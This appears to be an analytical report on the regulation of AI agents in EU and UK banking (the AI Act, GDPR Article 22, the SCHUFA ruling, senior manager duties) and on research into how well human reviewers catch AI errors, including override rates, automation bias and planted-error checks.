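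Vendor assessment falls outside the credit entry because the vendor is normally a company and the bank is checking whether its controls work, not whether it will repay a loan. Corporate lending does involve creditworthiness, but it also falls outside the entry because the borrower isn't a natural person. The Act treats AI that assesses a €400 loan to a student as high-risk, but not AI that assesses a €4 million loan to the oven maker.

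The AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank's own losses are mainly a matter for banking supervision. Deutsche Bank is still responsible under DORA for its vendor assessments, however the Act treats the agents that prepare them.

Some business loans do come close to the listing. A baker who trades under her own name, without a company, is a natural person. And if the oven maker's owner guarantees the loan personally, the bank may use AI to assess whether he could pay. The table shows how the credit entry and the EU's older rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would probably apply in the EU to the kinds of work that banks and insurers give to agents:

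| Use | AI Act credit entry | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a company's evidence as a vendor | No | No |
| Lending to a company | No | No |
| Scoring the owner who guarantees a company's loan | Probably | Yes, if the score largely decides the outcome |
| Lending to a sole trader or consumer | Probably for a sole trader, yes for a consumer | Yes, if no person really decides |
| Checking the source of a client's wealth | No | Yes, if the system in effect refuses the client |
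| Deciding a claim for spoiled food | No | Possibly, if the system refuses the claim |

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so lenders can't wait until December 2027 to comply with this part of the law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of a loan is the standard example.

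A firm can make such automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision. Germany has used the exception for national law to let insurers decide claims automatically when they grant the customer's request. This would cover a German pet claim that Allianz's system pays in full, but not one that it refuses.

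Article 22 therefore gives a bank a reason to involve a person, since a decision that the person really makes isn't based solely on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that companies can't avoid the rule through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't binding, but Article 22 is, and a court could well interpret it similarly.

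In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company calculated a credit score and a person at another company made the lending decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

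The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that SCHUFA only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

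The Court was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The woman could ask the bank to explain the score, but the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew, but wouldn't have had to meet the conditions in Article 22.

The ruling matters for agents because a recommendation can count as an automated decision even when someone else formally makes the decision. Suppose a software company's agent rates loan applicants for 30 lenders, and the lenders reject 99% of applicants with a low rating. The software company would probably have to comply with Article 22 itself, even though a loan officer signed every rejection.

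The ruling's implications for an agent inside a single bank are less clear. The bank is responsible for both the proposal and the decision, so there is no gap in responsibility between two companies to close. A court could ask whether the loan officer's involvement was real. The override rate could become evidence. If officers accept 99% of the agent's proposed refusals, the applicant's lawyer will argue that the agent decides, while the bank will argue that the agent is nearly always right. The rate alone can't settle this, but a blind check of the same applications would help.

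### Britain's senior managers

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and applies its existing financial rules to agents. The most distinctive of these rules make named individuals responsible. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, binding law lets the regulators act against her personally, including with a fine, provided they prove that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

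The regime also requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to delegate her responsibilities only to "an appropriate person" and to oversee that person effectively. An AI agent isn't a person, so she can't meet this duty by delegating to an agent. She has to delegate to an employee who runs the agent and make sure that the employee keeps it under control. Jonathan Hall's argument in November 2026 that agents bring a new age of delegation fits easily into a regime like this.

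The British approach puts pressure on the person who sets reviewers' workloads. Ruth has 19 seconds for each approval and can't do much about it. If she worked for a British bank and a bad payment led to a breach, the regulator could ask the senior manager in charge of payments why they thought 19 seconds was enough. The main weakness is that regulators usually ask only after something has gone wrong.

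British data protection law has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with new rules that let a firm make most significant decisions automatically. The firm still has to tell the person about the decision and let her comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define more precisely what that means.

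British lenders therefore have less reason than EU lenders to have a person review every loan decision, but they need people who can properly reconsider decisions that applicants contest. This could suit reviewers, who would see fewer cases, each with the applicant's reasons for thinking the decision was wrong. It would not help applicants who don't know they have grounds to complain.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year clarifying how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they are responsible for. The FCA's expectations for agents partly address this by keeping responsibility with firms and their senior managers, but the meaning of "reasonable steps" will remain vague until there are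 cases to learn from.

### Flexible guidance or fixed duties

Industry groups generally want guidance to stay flexible. GFMA urged the Financial Stability Board to remain "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral", and not to let its practices and case studies turn into prescriptive rules. The Business Times reports strong support for a similar approach among respondents to MAS's consultation. These groups represent firms that would bear the cost of stricter rules, but their argument can still be judged on its merits.

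A duty to review everything can make each review worse. In the address example, the reviewer caught nine errors when she had to approve all 3,000 corrections, and 18 when the bank used good conditions to select 300 for her to review. A law requiring approval of every correction would rule out the better arrangement, while flexible guidance allows it and lets the bank change the conditions as it learns what kinds of errors its agents make.

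Fixed rules also become outdated. EU lawmakers wrote the high-risk list before banks had agents that could write a corporate credit memo or release a payment. The OCC's tiers would cover both because they depend on what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. The EU then had to postpone the high-risk duties, so lenders will not have to comply with Article 14 until more than three years after the Act entered into force.

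The first argument for fixed duties is that fines can make it unprofitable to cut back on human review. Suppose a bank with €30 billion in annual revenue could save €4 million a year by giving its reviewers half as much time. Under guidance that carries no penalty, it would risk only a reprimand. Under the AI Act, it could be fined up to €900 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but even a €20 million fine would outweigh the saving if the chance of one were above 20% a year. A duty that binds every lender also protects careful banks from being undercut by competitors that spend less on review.

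Fixed duties can also give rights to the people affected. A consumer can use Article 22 to demand that a human review her case. The OCC's framework is for examiners, so she can't invoke it and would probably never learn that her bank had failed to meet it.

Consumer advocates and the industry disagree more about the remedy than about the dangers. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, broadly agreed with the Financial Stability Board's list of risks in its *Response to Consultation*, as did the industry group GFMA.

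The choice between the two approaches is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the binding texts are vague about what makes review meaningful. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, and the OCC looks for expertise, information, authority and capacity. A regulator could easily prove that a bank had no reviewer or no stop button, but would find it much harder to prove that a trained reviewer with full authority had stopped paying attention. A bank that fears a fine therefore has the most reason to invest in what is easy to prove, such as training certificates and signatures.

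Binding duties are therefore likely to work best for what an outsider can verify, such as a way to reject a proposal, a log of how long each review took and a customer's right to a second look. Flexible guidance suits the choice of which cases need approval, since this depends on the task and changes with the agents. A rule could also require banks to test and report how many errors their reviewers catch, but leave them free to organise the reviews as they like. None of the supervisors or laws discussed here sets a minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch.

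## How well human reviewers catch an AI system's errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems already in use, which found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work.

An experiment on human review is easier to judge if it reports both how often people corrected a wrong output and how often they changed a right one to a wrong one. A reviewer who rejects everything lets no errors through, but her review is useless because she also rejects every correct output. Few researchers report both rates, and most studies of lending involve older machine-learning models rather than agents. These studies are still informative because the loan officer's position is much the same with an agent, in that she sees a recommendation and can overrule it.

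### Loan officers who can overrule a model

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies 18,490 small business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The lender's AI model recommends whether to approve each application, and on what terms. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

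The 24 officers in the study earned an average profit of CNY 13,153 per loan. Chen and colleagues estimate that the AI's recommendations would have earned CNY 12,109, so the officers added about 9%. They reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, but raised the average because they increased profit more often than they reduced it. Relative to the amount lent, though, their largest reductions were about twice the size of their largest increases.

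The estimate probably overstates the officers' performance. Liu (2026), in a critique that shares the paper's title, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, points out that nobody knows how the loans would have performed on the AI's terms. Suppose the AI recommends CNY 100,000 for one year, the officer lends CNY 200,000 for two, and the borrower defaults. Chen and colleagues assume the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so their estimate misses any default the officer caused by lending too much. The lender also can't keep data on rejected applications, so the study doesn't show how often officers turned down good borrowers whom the AI would have accepted.

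*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. Together they outperformed either one alone. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse.

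Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a credit information company that suggests how much credit suppliers should give their customers. They randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider to adjust the suggested amount. Suppliers with the slider ended up with less risky customers overall, but the improvement came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor social media. Where suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but also won more sales. Costello sat on the credit information company's advisory board.

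Later results are mixed. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse than the algorithm on complex and risky ones. This is a problem for banks that plan to automate easy loans and leave hard ones to staff. However, car loans are far more alike than corporate loans, and the experiment did not test how well people review an algorithm's work, only how they compare with it.

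### The European Commission's experiment

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Bankers earned more if their chosen borrower had paid back more. About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI models, a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

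Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Yet even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They earned no more with AI than without it, so they must have disregarded a lot of good advice.

The reviewers also did not filter out the discrimination. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and when given the generic model's grades, they discriminated against women and Italians. The paper doesn't report how many wrong recommendations reviewers corrected or how many right ones they changed for the worse. "Wrong" could also mean either unfair or inaccurate here, since the generic model was unfair but predicted repayment more accurately.

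Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system even when it outperforms them. The stakes were a few euros and nobody told participants how their choices had turned out, so bank staff might learn to use such a model better over time. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

### Checking what a language model wrote

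In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how people treat right and wrong answers from a language model. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers they had prepared using AI chatbots. The answers came with or without an explanation and clickable sources.

Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so people who saw them probably overrode fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones. Sources, by contrast, made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. The loan evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment also responded to contradictions, such as when a model highlighted factors that didn't fit together.

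A citation can also show how a system calculated a number. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for website data. A chatbot might report that 31.3% of a shop's South African mobile users abandoned their carts. A reader who points at the figure sees that 67.3% of those users put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all those users, not just the ones with a cart.

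In two experiments with 90 people each, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate than giving no explanation did. They made wrong claims seem less accurate than either giving no explanation or showing the program code did. The researchers were testing their own tool, and they measured how accurate claims seemed, not how many errors people caught. Still, the idea would suit credit memos, where an officer could point at a debt ratio and see which loans the agents had counted.

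An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because it involves many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the final output. Showing them every step isn't enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that people who checked a long record of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects.

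*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A bank therefore learns little from asking reviewers how sure they are, and a log showing that a reviewer opened every document doesn't prove that she checked the right thing.

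Questioning the system may not help much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who questioned a language model about its answer were more accurate than the model alone. DBS's relationship managers question their draft credit memos in a similar way, though they know far more about their clients than the participants knew about the questions.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer with automation bias stops forming her own view of the case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that she then has nothing to compare the AI system's output with, so she doesn't notice when it is wrong.

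Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who thinks about the case, like the credit officer who cut the agents' growth forecast but not by enough. Warning her to pay attention wouldn't have helped much, because she was already paying attention.

Tired reviewers tend to approve decisions without much thought. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value at the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays. Measures of fatigue and algorithm aversion were associated with a loss of roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the amount lent, depending on the measure. The officers' average gain across all loans was only about 0.2%, so a tired officer could easily be worse than having no officer.

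Rare errors are harder to find. Psychologists have studied this with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. People miss a larger share of the weapons when few bags contain one. They give up sooner on each bag and need stronger evidence before they report a weapon.

A vendor assessor could respond in the same way. If one file in three has a deficient control, she expects to find a problem and keeps reading. If only one in 200 does, she finds nothing in nearly every file, and stopping early seems sensible. The effect may be larger or smaller for her, because reading a test report is different from looking at an image.

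### How a better agent can weaken its reviewer

A more accurate agent makes fewer errors and gives its reviewer more reason to trust it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether this makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received.

In one study, recruiters with a better AI assessed job applications less accurately than those with a worse one, according to the abstract published by the Innovation Growth Lab. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés and, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended.

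A bank can calculate how far an assessor's catch rate can fall before a more accurate agent leads to worse decisions. Suppose an agent gets 100 out of 1,000 vendor ratings wrong and the assessor catches 70 of those errors, so 30 get through. A new version gets only 50 wrong. If the assessor still catches 70% of the errors, 15 get through. If she pays less attention and catches only 30%, 35 get through, which is more than with the old version. She has to catch at least 40% to keep the number at 30 or below.

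When an agent makes half as many errors, fewer get past the reviewer unless the share she misses at least doubles. If she already misses more than half, that share can't double, so the improvement always helps. Banks with careful reviewers therefore have the most to lose from an upgrade.

A bank shouldn't choose a worse agent to keep its reviewers alert, but it can't assume that a detection rate it measured with last year's agent still applies to this year's.

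### What a reviewer knows that the system doesn't

The best argument for human review is that the reviewer may have information the system lacks. At the Chinese lender, one officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to help repay the loan if necessary. Another learned that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Officers added more value on loans where their comments included such information.

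Several other studies support this argument. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment improved on the model only for firms that had published almost nothing about themselves. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

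*Second Opinions* studies LendingClub, an American lender that randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Reviewers changed the interest rates the algorithm had set. Their changes helped predict defaults even among borrowers with identical credit profiles, so the reviewers had noticed a risk that the algorithm missed.

Closeness to a borrower can also do harm. The Chinese officers added less value when they came from the borrower's hometown, and this effect was more than twice as large as the benefit of any kind of useful information that Chen and colleagues measured. Liu adds that the benefit of such information may be overstated, because an officer who hears good news is more likely to approve the loan, and the data include only approved loans.

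This argument best supports review by people who have information the agent lacks. A relationship manager who has visited the oven maker's factory knows things that aren't in the annual report. An employee who sees only an agent's summary has less information than the agent had. Ruth, who approves corrected addresses, seldom has any information of her own, so a second database could probably do much of her checking. A bank that wants its reviewers to catch more than slips could give them a source the agent doesn't have, such as a phone call to the vendor.

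### How to read an override rate

Banks can easily count how often reviewers change or reject an agent's proposals, but the same rate can come from very different situations. In this invented example, each reviewer receives 1,000 proposals and overrides 50 of them:

| Situation | Agent's errors | Errors corrected | Right proposals spoiled | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewer | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5% | 10 |
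| Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 45 | 5 | 5% | 160 |
| Excellent agent, distrustful reviewer | 10 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 50 |

The poor agent's reviewer appears as active as the good agent's but misses 155 errors. The distrustful reviewer leaves five times as many errors as the agent made.

In a loan experiment by Wang and colleagues, evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons didn't disagree with it much more often, according to ASU News, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. A manager who tracked only the override rate would have missed the improvement.

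The override rate also depends on which cases are counted. In Chen and colleagues' study, 61% of the loans went to applicants whom the AI had recommended rejecting. The share of all recommendations that officers overrode could be much lower, because the 61% leaves out every application that both the AI and the officer rejected. For example, if the officers approved 1,000 loans, 610 of them against the AI's advice, and agreed with the AI on 4,000 rejections, they would have overridden 12% of its recommendations.

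Blind checks should cover both overridden and accepted proposals. Trends in the override rate are also useful if only one thing has changed. If a reviewer's workload doubles and her override rate halves in the same week, with no change to the agent, she has probably stopped reading the proposals. If the rate halves after the agent is upgraded, the agent may be better, the reviewer may be less careful, or both.

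### The evidence for the remedies

Reviewers who judge a case before they see the agent's answer can't anchor on it. They probably have to do this for each case, not just state their general preferences in advance. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals in their study which characteristics they preferred before showing them any grades, and the AI still influenced their choices. Judging every case first would use up most of the time that agents save, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it against a better one. A bank could have reviewers judge first in a random tenth of its cases and compare the results with the rest.

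Planting errors is a good way to measure how many a reviewer catches. Law and colleagues did this in their experiment on wrong claims, and airports insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is probably between about 56% and 81%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should keep her searching for longer. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches every altered date may still miss a false report of a recovery test that never took place. The bank must also remove the planted errors before they affect a decision.

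Random second reviews prevent few errors directly. If 5% of cases get a second review that catches 70% of the remaining errors in those cases, only 3.5% of all remaining errors are removed. Random reviews are much more useful for measuring the effect of human review. LendingClub chose borrowers for verification at random, which let researchers estimate this effect on otherwise identical borrowers. A bank could do the same by sending reviewers a random sample of the low-risk cases that normally go through without review.

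Reviewers may also take more care when they know that somebody will check their results. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to evaluate officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Chen and colleagues found that after this change, useful information added more value and problems such as personal ties did less harm. But fatigue and algorithm aversion did more harm, perhaps because the officers were under greater pressure.

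Kim and colleagues report that some ways of showing a language model's uncertainty helped people decide when to rely on it and others didn't. The evidence is better for pointing out contradictions, which helped both the people answering factual questions and the loan evaluators. An agent that lists a vendor's recovery strategies beside the vendor's test results would expose any mismatch between them in the same way.

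A system can also present arguments for both possible answers. In *Confirmation bias*, people who saw such arguments moved less towards the model's answer. On average, they roughly tripled their estimate of the odds that it was right, while people who didn't see the arguments raised theirs fivefold. Seeing both arguments makes people more cautious, which helps only when the model is wrong.

Minimum review times have the weakest support. The recruiters with worse AI spent longer on the résumés and were more accurate, but they took longer because they were paying attention. A timer might only make an inattentive reviewer wait. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked actively and still missed the decisive evidence. However, a minimum time would force a bank to employ enough reviewers, which would clearly help a reviewer who has 19 seconds per case.

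### Independent tests of agents on financial documents

How much review is needed also depends on how often the agents are wrong, and the banks' error rates are self-reported. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), published in October, is an independent test on financial documents. It has 70 questions, each with one numerical answer, about decades of scanned records. The agent has to search an online drive for the right file, read the scanned pages with a separate tool and work out the number.

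In the test, ten agents each attempted every question three times. The weakest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra running in the company's Codex software, succeeded in about 35 of its 210 attempts (16.7%). Every agent solved fewer questions when the scans were blurry.

That 16.7% isn't comparable to the 90% accuracy that Deutsche Bank reports for its vendor assessments, because it is the worst of ten results and the tasks differ. The bank's agents receive a vendor's files instead of having to find them in an archive. They also choose between a few possible ratings, so a system that rated every control effective would often be right by luck, whereas a number in a 1950s table is very hard to guess. The test is more useful as a warning about document quality. A bank whose vendors send photographed certificates should measure accuracy on those separately.

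Independent tests also show how to prepare the right answers. For *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (2026), 12 people with professional qualifications in finance or accounting annotated 10,000 American company filings, and a senior analyst settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even experts disagreed on some facts in company filings, and would probably disagree more about whether a vendor's recovery test was adequate.

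Writing a credit memo takes more than finding a number. *Fin-RATE* (2026) criticises earlier tests for asking questions far simpler than analysts' real work, and its own tasks combine information from several documents, periods and companies. *FinProBench* (2026) comes closer to testing complete pieces of work. It draws on 1,723 professional documents from China's financial industry and covers 161 types of work product from 57 roles, including credit rating analysts and compliance officers.

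A bank can't work out how many reviewers it needs from accuracy figures alone, even if they are perfectly comparable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. The system that needed fewer reviews was probably better at flagging its doubtful answers, so reviewers wasted less time on correct ones.
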